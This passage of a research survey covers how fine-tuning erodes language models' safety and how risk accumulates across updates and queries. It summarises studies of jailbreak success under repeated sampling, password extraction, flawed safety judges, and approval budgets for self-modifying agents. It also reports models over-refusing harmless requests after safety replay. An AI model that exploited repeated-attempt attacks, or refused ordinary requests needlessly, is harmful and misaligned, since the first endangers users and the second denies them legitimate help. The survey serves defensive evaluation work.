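Supervised replay more than restored the safety lost in fine-tuning. Mistral complied with far fewer harmful requests than it did at the start, but it refused two thirds of the harmless ones, up from about one in eight. Llama already refused most of the harmless requests in this first set, so the increase in refusals is clearer on XSTest, another set of harmless requests, where its refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Distillation kept each model close to its original behaviour, so Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones in the first set.

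Developers can adjust this trade-off. In two of the Mistral sequences, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. The model's refusal rate on harmless OR-Bench requests was then 11 to 15 points lower, and its attack success rate was one to six points higher. They would have missed the extra refusals caused by replay if they had measured only attacks and task performance, because Mistral's average score on code was between 53 and 54 with or without replay.

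Replay also removed most of the dependence on order. With both forms of replay, the final attack success rate across all six task orders was between 6.2% and 8.8% on Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% on Llama. A company that repeated the same replay with every update might prevent safety losses from accumulating, though this was tested on sequences of only three tasks.

Restoring a model's safety after fine-tuning can take very little training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 harmless examples made them comply with most harmful requests. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. In one case, making the model begin its answers with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any retraining. The researchers conclude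 that the model still detects harmful requests internally, and that fine-tuning mainly disrupts the late step that turns this detection into a refusal.

The repaired models were tested on knowledge and reading, which wouldn't show whether they had begun to refuse more harmless requests. SafeAnchor's eight benchmarks don't measure this either. Both repairs may therefore make the models less useful than these results suggest.

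A successful repair restores a budget that records the measured attack success rate, and the developer can count from the new, lower rate. It doesn't restore a budget that records the log-ratio bound, because the repair is one more update with an unknown $\varepsilon$, and a test with 240 requests can't show that a one-in-a-million failure is still that rare.

### What predicts the loss

To deduct each update from a budget, a developer needs a measurable quantity that predicts how much safety is lost. The obvious candidates are the number of updates, the amount of data, the distance the weights move and the change in the model's outputs. None is reliable enough to determine how much to deduct, although the change in outputs comes closest.

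Ruellan and Benavides-Prado roughly tested the effect of the number of updates by training each model on 5,000 code examples in three rounds instead of one. Splitting the data made almost no difference on Llama, where the attack success rate rose by 22.9 points, compared with 24.6 after a single round. On Mistral, it more than doubled the increase, from 7.1 points to 17.5.

The amount of data predicts little about how much safety is lost unless one also knows the training method. When Guo, Chen and colleagues retrained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%, while 5,000 raised it to 71.2%. The 100-example update multiplied the rate by 12, a log-ratio of 2.5, which is as much as five updates in the example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. With LoRA, the amount of data mattered much more, and the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and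 44.8% after 5,000.

The amount of safety lost also depends on which examples are used. Bach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on different selections of 3,000 examples from the same harmless dataset. The attack success rate was 18.4% with the examples that had the largest gradients, meaning those that push the model's weights to change the most, and 5.8% with examples that had medium gradients.

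The distance a model moves during fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much safety it loses, because direction and starting point also matter. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the fastest movement did the least damage. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found something similar when they measured how far training turned the *refusal direction*, the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. On Mistral, ordinary fine-tuning and supervised replay turned it by almost the same amount, with cosine similarities to the original of 0.74 and 0.72, but one model complied with 69.6% of the harmful requests and the other with 1.0%.

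Springer and colleagues tried to improve on plain distance with an overlap score that counts movement in the sensitive directions more heavily. When they retrained all the weights of two small models, the score separated most of the risky datasets from the safe ones. But it missed a set of 100 harmless-looking instructions that did serious damage, and it didn't clearly work with LoRA, the method used in most of the sequential experiments.

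Divergence between the outputs of the old and new models works somewhat better. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the same log-ratio whose maximum the bound limits. When Bach and colleagues compared training examples, a larger divergence from the original model went with a higher attack success rate on both models they tested. But the scale differed between models. The attack success rate was 15.1% at a divergence of 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 5.8% at 0.17 for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer would have to calibrate separately for each model how much of the budget a given divergence uses.

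Limiting average divergence also doesn't limit rare failures. A harmful output could go from one in a million to one in a hundred while the average, taken over the original model's outputs, rises by only about 0.01. When Bach and colleagues penalised divergence over a sequence of four tasks, the average attack success rate fell only from 36.7% to 33.5% on Qwen and from 44.2% to 43.6% on Llama. Distillation, which also penalises departures from the original model's outputs, kept both of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models slightly below their original rates. Distillation may have worked better because it compares outputs on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them, where a small change is most likely to matter.

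## How does risk grow with the number of queries?

Unlike fine-tuning, answering a query doesn't change the model. A red-team query only reveals a risk that already exists, while each use in deployment is another chance for harm. A budget for the risk from queries should therefore count deployment uses and exclude tests. Test results affect later risk only if someone acts on them, for example by patching a failure or using it to write a better attack.

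### Adding up exposure

Suppose the $i$-th use of a model has a probability $p_i$ of producing a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers in $K$ uses is the sum of these probabilities, whether or not the uses are independent. The chance of at least one harmful answer can't be larger than that expected number, because whenever there is at least one, the count is 1 or more. This gives the *union bound*:

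$$\Pr[\text{at least one harmful answer}] \le \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i.$$

If the uses are independent, the chance that none of them goes wrong is the product of the separate chances. The chance of at least one harmful answer is then

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{K}(1 - p_i),$$

which becomes the familiar $1 - (1-p)^K$ when every use has the same probability $p$.

For a million uses with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer each, the expected number of harmful answers is one. The union bound allows a probability of up to 100% that at least one answer is harmful, and the probability is 63% if the uses are independent. If a single fault made either all the answers harmful or none, the probability would be only one in a million, but that fault would produce a million harmful answers. The expected number is one in every case. It is easier to budget than the probability because it adds up exactly, even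 if nobody knows how the failures depend on one another.

### What a clean test allows

Suppose the company draws 3,000 prompts at random from past use, runs a new version of the model on them and finds no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about one in 1,000, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ clean trials is about $3/n$.

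A million similar uses could therefore still produce up to about 1,000 harmful answers on average. To lower that limit to one, the company would need three million clean trials.

The company releases five versions a year and would need a fresh sample for each. If 3,000 trials of a version produce no failures, its failure rate is at most about 1.5 in 1,000, at 99% confidence. By the union bound, the chance that any of the five limits is wrong is at most 5%. If all five hold, the expected number of failures in a million uses over the year is at most about 1,500, however the uses are divided among the versions.

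The calculation assumes that future users behave like past ones and that the judge misses nothing. If the judge overlooks half of all harmful answers, the limit doubles. The calculation also doesn't apply to the red team's 4,000 queries, because the team picks its prompts deliberately. If the red team finds no harmful answers, the model could be very safe, or the team could have looked in the wrong places.

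Importance sampling, a standard method for rare events, can measure a low failure rate on a single prompt with fewer samples than ordinary sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) draw answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as probable in the copy as in the original, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would find no failures about 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights.

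### Why an average rate misleads

Suppose half of all prompts never produce a harmful answer and the other half produce one 2% of the time, for an average rate of 1%. If someone picks one prompt at random and tries it 500 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 50%, because a prompt from the second half will almost certainly produce one and a prompt from the first half never will. Putting the average rate into the formula for independent tries would instead give 99%.

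The 99% figure would be right if each of the 500 tries used a new random prompt. The expected number of harmful answers is five whether the prompts are new or a single prompt is repeated, but with a repeated prompt, five is the average of none and ten.

The same average success rate per try can lead to very different risks over many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled repeated answers from two Llama 2 models under 49 settings, some of which made the answers more random. The average success rate of a single try stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success on each try to a slightly higher one.

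Angell and colleagues measured how many requests have such small probabilities by sending 313 undisguised harmful requests to five models trained to refuse. For each request, the table compares one answer in the model's most probable wording with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Harmful in a single answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
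| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge labeled which answers were harmful, so some of the increase may come from its mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, even a model that always refused would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once on each request. If the judge's errors were spread evenly over the requests, Olmo's low figure shows that its error rate on Olmo's answers was lower than that. It may have been less accurate on the other models' answers.

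### The Beta model for repeated attempts

To predict the effect of more attempts, one needs to know how the probabilities are spread over the requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A request with success probability $\theta$ per attempt has a chance of $(1-\theta)^N$ of producing no harmful answer in $N$ attempts. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that are still unsuccessful:

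$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx C\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and $C$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share falls much more slowly than it would if all requests had the same probability, because the easy ones succeed early and the hard ones remain. With $\alpha = 0.3$, making ten times as many attempts halves the remaining share. If 60% of requests have produced a harmful answer after 100 attempts each, 80% will have done so after 1,000 and 90% after 10,000.

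Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests in twelve set-ups, which combined three attack methods, two models and two judges. They collected 10,000 attempts per request, then used 100 of them to predict the attack success rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed rate as its true rate, was off by 12.0 points. It gives a request with no success in 100 attempts no chance of ever succeeding, although 100 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 3% per attempt.

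The spread can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other. Single-attempt rates could similarly mislead a company comparing two versions of its model.

The remaining errors were mostly in the unsafe direction, with the forecast too low in nine of the twelve set-ups. In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% when the actual rate was 88.6%. The Beta distribution itself passed a statistical test of fit in nine set-ups.

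More seriously, the Beta model implies that every request will eventually succeed, which is wrong for the earlier example, where half of the prompts never do. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a group of requests whose probability of success is exactly zero, which caps the overall success rate. However, no number of failed attempts can prove that a request belongs in that group. The fitted parameters also apply only to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, so the company would have to refit them after every update.

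### Forecasting the worst prompt

The Beta model predicts what happens when someone makes more attempts at the same requests. A deployed model also receives prompts that nobody has tested, and the most dangerous of a million prompts is probably worse than the most dangerous of a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how much worse using extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums:

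1. They measure the probability $p$ that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour, even if it is tiny.
2. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
4. They extend the line to the point where $S(\psi) = 1/n$, which gives the score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed.

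On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, one prompt in 10,000 will have a probability above 0.2%, one in 100,000 above 1.7%, and one in a million above 6.5%. Jones and colleagues can then estimate the chance of at least one failure in deployment by drawing probabilities from the forecast distribution and putting them into the formula for independent uses.

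Researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the risk from the worst query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler forecast, which assumed that scores were normally distributed, was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts of the chance of any failure, based on 1,000 queries, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

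Such a forecast can warn of a problem, but it is too rough to set a precise limit on use. Jones and colleagues also saved computation by mostly measuring the probability of one harmful sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

Angell and colleagues avoided this shortcut by estimating the probability of any harmful answer. They had a model reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways, then used 30% of the resulting prompts to predict the worst-case risk on the rest. The predictions were close, but they split the prompts randomly, so nearly every request had rewordings in both groups. This makes the task easier than predicting the risk for new requests.

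The extreme-value method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the test data and that the test contains the kinds of prompts that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that both assumptions can be wrong. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast was too low for all eleven models.

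In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and about one prompt in 300 was of a kind especially effective at extracting it. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, the forecast line was fitted only to ordinary prompts and could not account for the more effective ones. When the test contained only the mildest kind of prompt, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled.

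Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast is accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. But a forecast can be accurate even when the model is very unsafe. A version of the fine-tuning without safeguards improved the forecast partly by making the model worse, and the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

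### Judges make more mistakes over many attempts

All of these methods assume the judge's verdicts are correct. But a judge's false alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts, and if they are independent, they follow the same formula as real failures. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a judge with a 1% error rate would count about 39.5% of requests as successful attacks after 50 attempts each, even if every answer was harmless.

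They also sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each. All three of their judging methods gave a success rate of 0% for a single attempt. After 100 attempts, the rate was 100% according to a search for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a language model with written scoring rules. An informal manual check gave about 42%. Repetition did produce harmful answers, but more than half of the apparent increase under the refusal-phrase search came from incoherent or irrelevant answers.

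Human checks of answers that an automatic judge had already flagged were even less favourable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 such answers, mostly from attacks on four models. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper reverses the percentages for the two groups, but its distribution of ratings fits the counts.) Other automatic judges did little better than chance at telling the two groups apart. Judges may do better on ordinary answers, because the sample left out plain refusals, which they classify easily.

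One remedy in the paper is to require several flagged answers before counting an attack as successful. In the example with a 1% error rate and 50 attempts, requiring two flags would reduce the share of false successes from 39.5% to about 9%. It would also miss some requests that produced only one harmful answer, which matters if one such answer could do serious damage.

The number of attempts affects comparisons between attacks as much as the judge does, and much of an attack's apparent strength can come from extra attempts. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, one attack method had a success rate of 64% and another 32%. When they allowed both at most five answers per request, the first method's rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%, although they had also changed how the first method searched. Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeating plain requests 50 times succeeded on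 83% of them, compared with 88% for the best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study with a slightly different judge.

*Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many comparisons still use each method's original search settings, and instead gives all methods the same number of calls to the target model. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend fixing the number of attempts before the test. A company comparing December's model with January's needs to fix the number of attempts in advance and use the same judge for both.

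### Attackers who learn from each answer

The formula for independent attempts can still give an upper bound on risk when the attacker chooses each prompt in light of earlier answers. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the next attempt has a probability of at most $\bar p$ of succeeding. The chance that all $K$ attempts fail is then at least $(1-\bar p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is at most $1-(1-\bar p)^K$. As with adaptive composition in differential privacy, the limit $\bar p$ has to hold for every possible history.

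But nobody knows a useful value of $\bar p$ for a chat model, because it would have to cover the worst prompt an attacker could find. The average over random prompts can be far lower than this worst case. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings, not meant to defeat the model's safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised it from about one in a million to 19%. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer would rise from about one in 100,000 to 88%.

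Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt and that the mix of prompts is the same in deployment as in the test. An attacker who finds an effective wording can repeat it or publish it, which changes that mix. The company can then no longer use its earlier clean sample to put an upper limit on the expected number of failures, even though the model hasn't changed.

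## Can a fixed error budget govern a series of model updates?

An error budget limits the chance of ever approving an update that fails a stated standard. A company can control that chance through its tests, without forecasting how much harm an update might do. Regulators of medical software considered such limits early, because manufacturers can change an algorithm much more easily than a drug.

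### Bio-creep

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve only "locked" algorithms, so every later change needed a separate review. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers agree on a procedure for changes in advance and then release updates without asking again. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examined what such a procedure would have to include.

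Their main worry was *bio-creep*, a problem known from drug trials. Many trials test only for *non-inferiority*, which means showing that a new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a small tolerance. If each approved drug becomes the comparison for the next, these small losses can add up until the latest drug is much worse than the first.

The company with five updates a year had this problem. Its two-point rule let the attack success rate rise from 4% to 9%, one point at a time.

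All five approvals were correct under the rule, so even perfect tests would have allowed the decline, and an error budget would have recorded no errors. Comparing each update with January's version would have stopped the third update. But that version is a weak standard once the model has improved. A model that had reached 1% could go back up to 6% in one update and still pass.

Feng and colleagues therefore call an approval bad if the update is unacceptable compared with even one version approved earlier. An acceptable update must be within the tolerance on every measure and better on at least one.

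Requiring each update to improve at least one measure doesn't by itself prevent bio-creep. In one of their simulations, an update loses 2.5 points on one measure, such as the share of sick patients detected, and gains 1.25 on another, such as the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. The next update does the reverse. Every pair of updates leaves both measures 1.25 points lower, even though each update looks like a reasonable trade.

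Noise adds to the problem because it can make an update look better than it is. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) measured how often this happens when developers accept every update with a higher validation score. In five collections of prediction tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on separate data. In the collection of twelve medical tasks, the figure was 20%. Among updates that had gained half a point or less, it was 38% to 64%.

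The BRIDGE method chooses an update on one part of the data, tests it on another and requires a clear margin. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less in every collection. But the method tests single updates and doesn't limit the errors over a series.

### Approval policies for medical software

Feng and colleagues treat approval as *online* testing, where updates arrive one after another and the manufacturer must decide on each without knowing how many will follow. They simulated six policies, two of which allow updates while limiting errors over time.

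One of these policies limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of 15 time steps. It starts with an error budget of 0.2, deducts an amount when a test begins, and restores that amount once the test has left the window. Each test compares a candidate with the approved versions from oldest to newest, and the candidate fails at the first one it can't match. A bad candidate can therefore be approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should have failed, so the policy doesn't have to divide a test's error level among the comparisons.

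The other policy limits the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements, so a manufacturer that keeps proving improvements can make more attempts. The ratio doesn't use the total number of approvals, because a manufacturer could inflate that total by switching back and forth between two equally good versions.

The table shows the average sensitivity (the share of true cases detected) over 50 runs. In the "declining" runs, updates make the small trades described above. In the "alternating" runs, updates improve for a while, then alternately worsen and improve. In the "improving" runs, each update is four points better than the latest approved version.

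| Policy | Declining: at the end | Alternating: at the end | Improving: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Limit bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Limit the ratio | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

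Comparing updates only with the latest version allowed bio-creep in the declining runs, and comparing them only with the original did badly in the alternating runs. The policies with error limits stayed within about one point of the best result in both. In the improving runs, however, they made patients wait longer for better versions, although all the policies that allowed updates ended those runs at about 80%.

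Like Apple's daily privacy allowance, a moving window limits the rate of errors but not the total. Over the 200 steps of the declining runs, it would allow two or three bad approvals. An infinitely long window would limit the total, but Feng and colleagues consider it too strict in most cases because the policy would never recover any of its budget.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a lifetime budget for AI systems that modify themselves. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after formally proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for a neural network, so the statistical version relies on tests with a known chance of error. The revised paper of 2026 sets out the procedure:

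1. Developers propose candidates and compare them on development data as often as they like.
2. They pick one and freeze it, along with the current model, the scoring rule and the test.
3. They reserve part of the error budget for this test before seeing any of its results.
4. They score both models on fresh evidence.
5. If the candidate passes at the reserved error level, it replaces the current model. Otherwise the current model stays. The reserved amount counts as spent either way.

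Let $\delta$ be the total budget, say 5%, and $\alpha_k$ the part reserved for test $k$. Let $H_k$ be the event that candidate $k$ is not a real improvement, and $A_k$ the event that it passes. A valid test ensures that, whatever happened before, a candidate that isn't an improvement passes with a probability of at most $\alpha_k$. The chance of ever making a false acceptance is then

$$\Pr\Big[\bigcup_k (H_k \cap A_k)\Big] \le \sum_k \Pr[H_k \cap A_k] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k\Big] \le \delta.$$

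The first inequality is the union bound. The second follows from the validity of each test, and it contains an expectation because developers may set $\alpha_k$ based on earlier results. The last holds because developers never reserve more than $\delta$ in total.

The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent of one another, and developers may use everything they have learned to design the next candidate. But each test must remain valid given that history, which rules out scoring every candidate on the same 500 requests.

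An equal split works if the company knows how many tests it will run. If it doesn't, it can use $\alpha_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$, which gives 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on. Each fraction $1/[k(k+1)]$ equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, so successive terms cancel and the infinite sum of the $\alpha_k$ is exactly $\delta$. Every test uses part of the budget, including the failed ones, so the company should use development data to narrow its twelve candidates to one before opening a test.

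Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither the budget nor the union bound is new. With an infinite window, the medical policy already limits the chance of any bad approval. The main difference is that the Statistical Gödel Machine requires a strict improvement over the current model. If all its acceptances are correct, the chosen score can never fall, so the probability of avoiding bio-creep in that score is at least 95%.

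### Relative and absolute standards

Strict improvement is an awkward standard for safety because most updates to a chat assistant have other aims, and the company would reject nearly all of them if each had to lower the attack success rate. Even a real reduction would be hard to prove. If the old version gave harmful answers to 20 of 500 fresh requests, an exact test at the 1% error level would pass an update with no new failures only if it fixed at least seven of the 20. An update with new failures would have to fix more.

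*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets two standards for adopting an update. The update must clearly improve on the current version in at least one chosen goal, and it must stay within a tolerance of a fixed reference version on every protected ability, which could include refusing harmful requests. To replace the reference, developers must test the new one against the old, and Lonkar derives a limit on the total loss along the chain of references.

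The tolerances then need a budget too. If the company accepts a total loss of two points over five updates and compares each update with the previous one, it can allow a loss of only 0.4 points per update. A test precise enough to confirm that an update stays within that limit needs about 25 times as many requests as a test with a two-point tolerance.

An absolute limit avoids the chain. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, used one for two AI data-analysis systems that keep changing. One system decided whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body like a reference product, and the other decided whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Both were meant to keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%. Without checks on updates, the rate reached 9.8% and 18.3%.

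Sun and colleagues tested each new version on freshly simulated data in which the correct answer was "no". They approved a version only if an upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate was at most 4.52%. The lifetime budget allowed a 0.5% chance of ever approving a version whose true rate exceeded 4.52%. The two systems' false-positive rates stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%. Their ability to detect real effects was 82% and 96% of what the best valid updates would have given them.

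A simulator can easily generate fresh evidence, but a safety team has to collect new harmful requests and judge the answers. Suppose the company sets an absolute limit of 5% on the attack success rate and tests a version whose true rate is 4%. At an error level of 1%, the company would need roughly 5,700 fresh requests to give this version a 90% chance of passing.

### E-values and early stopping

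Developers could do less testing if they stopped as soon as a candidate was clearly better, but repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test raises the error rate. They can avoid this problem by using an *e-value*, a nonnegative number calculated from the evidence. Its expected value is at most 1 if the candidate is no better than the current model.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) explains e-values through betting. A gambler starts with $1 and runs both models on the same problems. Whenever only one model gets a problem right, the gambler bets half the money that it is the candidate. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the candidate is no better, it wins at most half of these bets, so the gambler makes no profit on average. Eight wins in a row would turn $1 into $25.63.

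For an error level of 5%, developers accept the candidate once the money reaches $20. To see why this is safe, suppose the gambler stops at that point. The bets are fair at best, so the average final amount is at most $1. If more than 5% of such games reached $20, those games alone would bring the average above $1. The general result is *Ville's inequality*. If $E_n$ is the money after $n$ problems and the candidate is no better, then

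$$\Pr[E_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n] \le \alpha.$$

This covers all stopping points at once, so developers may check after every problem.

The best size of bet depends on how much better the candidate is, which nobody knows in advance. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the starting money among several gamblers who bet different fractions. If $X_i$ is the difference between the two models' scores on problem $i$, between −1 and 1, the total is

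$$E_n = \sum_j w_j \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda_j X_i).$$

Gambler $j$ starts with the amount $w_j$ and always bets the fraction $\lambda_j$. A lifetime budget changes only the threshold that the gamblers' total must reach. For the second test in the example, with $\alpha_2 = 0.83\%$, the threshold is $120 instead of $20.

PACE sets no lifetime error budget and instead uses a 5% budget for each candidate. ZayxShawn tested it on small language models that solved school mathematics problems while a second model suggested changes to their prompts. One real improvement was planted among noisy suggestions. The usual rule keeps any change that raises the score on a small test set, here 40 reused problems. Under that rule, 30% to 42% of the accepted changes didn't help. In five runs with each of two models, PACE accepted only the planted improvement.

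ZayxShawn also tried a correction across the series and dropped it because it sometimes missed the real improvement. But PACE's guarantee applies to one candidate at a time, so over 100 useless candidates it allows an average of five false acceptances.

### Is a lifetime budget worth the extra tests?

Wu and colleagues first tried their method on a problem small enough that they could know which updates were real improvements. The "model" was a program that approximates integrals by dividing the range of integration into 8 to 64 intervals, and its score was the share of 36 integrals it solved accurately enough. Each run had 40 proposed changes to the number of intervals. Every proposed change was first screened on eight sample problems, and some policies then required a test on up to 1,024 more. The table gives the results of 2,000 runs per policy.

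| Policy | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Lifetime budget of 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The lifetime budget produced no false acceptances in 2,000 runs, so its true rate is probably below 0.2%, but it required 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone. Under screening, every run with a false acceptance included an update that made the program worse, yet the average final score was less than two points lower. Later changes probably repaired much of the damage.

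Separate tests did as well as the lifetime budget and used slightly fewer evaluations. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate integrals, even screening alone made no false acceptances, and all three policies that allowed updates scored 61%. In that case, the lifetime budget used three times as many evaluations for no benefit.

A lifetime error budget reduced false acceptances in synthetic runs, where the researchers set the true effect of each candidate update. At least one false acceptance occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with the lifetime budget, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with separate tests. But 98.7% to 100% of this difference came from rejecting updates that had no effect. Even separate tests accepted a harmful update in at most one of 2,000 runs in each setting.

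The lifetime budget also blocked more good updates than separate tests did. It allowed 5.0 useful updates per run instead of 5.4 when the largest available gains were big, and 0.3 instead of 1.3 when they were smaller. The final score was lower under the lifetime budget in all four settings, so a developer who cared only about average quality would have preferred separate tests.

Separate 5% tests can do far worse in principle. If all 40 candidates were useless and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, 87% of runs would contain at least one false acceptance. Conditions in the synthetic runs were more favourable, since only about twelve of the 40 candidates had no effect, screening removed about two thirds of those, and only about 1% of the rest passed the test. A lifetime budget protects developers who can't count on such conditions.

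Wu and colleagues also ran the whole procedure once on a real neural network that classifies images, where each candidate changed the learning rate. The first candidate scored 11.9 points better on 25,000 test draws and replaced the old model. The next had scored 0.4 points better in development but scored 0.02 points worse in the test, so the procedure kept the current model. In a final check on 12,804 other images, the two models scored within 0.04 points of each other.

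This shows that the procedure can be carried out, but two decisions provide no evidence about its long-run error rate. Separate 5% tests would have led to the same decisions. The draws came from a fixed pool of images, so the guarantee covers accuracy on that pool, not on new images.

### Agents that edit their own tools

Two later papers apply statistical approval to AI agents that edit their own *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and code around an unchanged language model. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a system released in July that builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine.

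SEA corrects an easy-to-make accounting mistake. If test $k$ gets $\delta/[2k \ln^2(k+1)]$, a natural way to divide the budget, the amounts add up to about $1.69\,\delta$, so a supposed 5% budget would allow about 8.5%. Replacing the 2 with about 3.39 brings the total to $\delta$.

SEA's approval rule can allow small losses compared with the current version, so these losses could still add up over a series of approved edits, a problem known as bio-creep. Sengupta also does not prove that the whole system is safe, because an agent's edits change the data on which it is later tested.

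The experiments provide little evidence about the budget. In the one run that used SEA's approval test on its own, the test accepted no edits. The agent still solved 36 of 52 programming tasks, compared with 29 for a control with effectively the same configuration. A developer who kept whichever version scored higher would have mistaken this noise for a gain of seven tasks. Sengupta left the approval test out of the full system because one round took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the other parts combined.

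Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, published in September, study agents that learn from their failures. An edit that fixes failed tasks may break others that used to work. If $Z$ is the agent's failure rate, $L$ is how much the failed tasks add to the overall score after the edit, and $D$ is the average size of the change on tasks it already handled, then

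$$\text{overall gain} \ge L - (1 - Z)D.$$

Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks. An edit fixes a third of those, adding ten points overall, and changes results on the other tasks by at most five points on average. The agent then gains at least $10 - 0.7 \times 5 = 6.5$ points.

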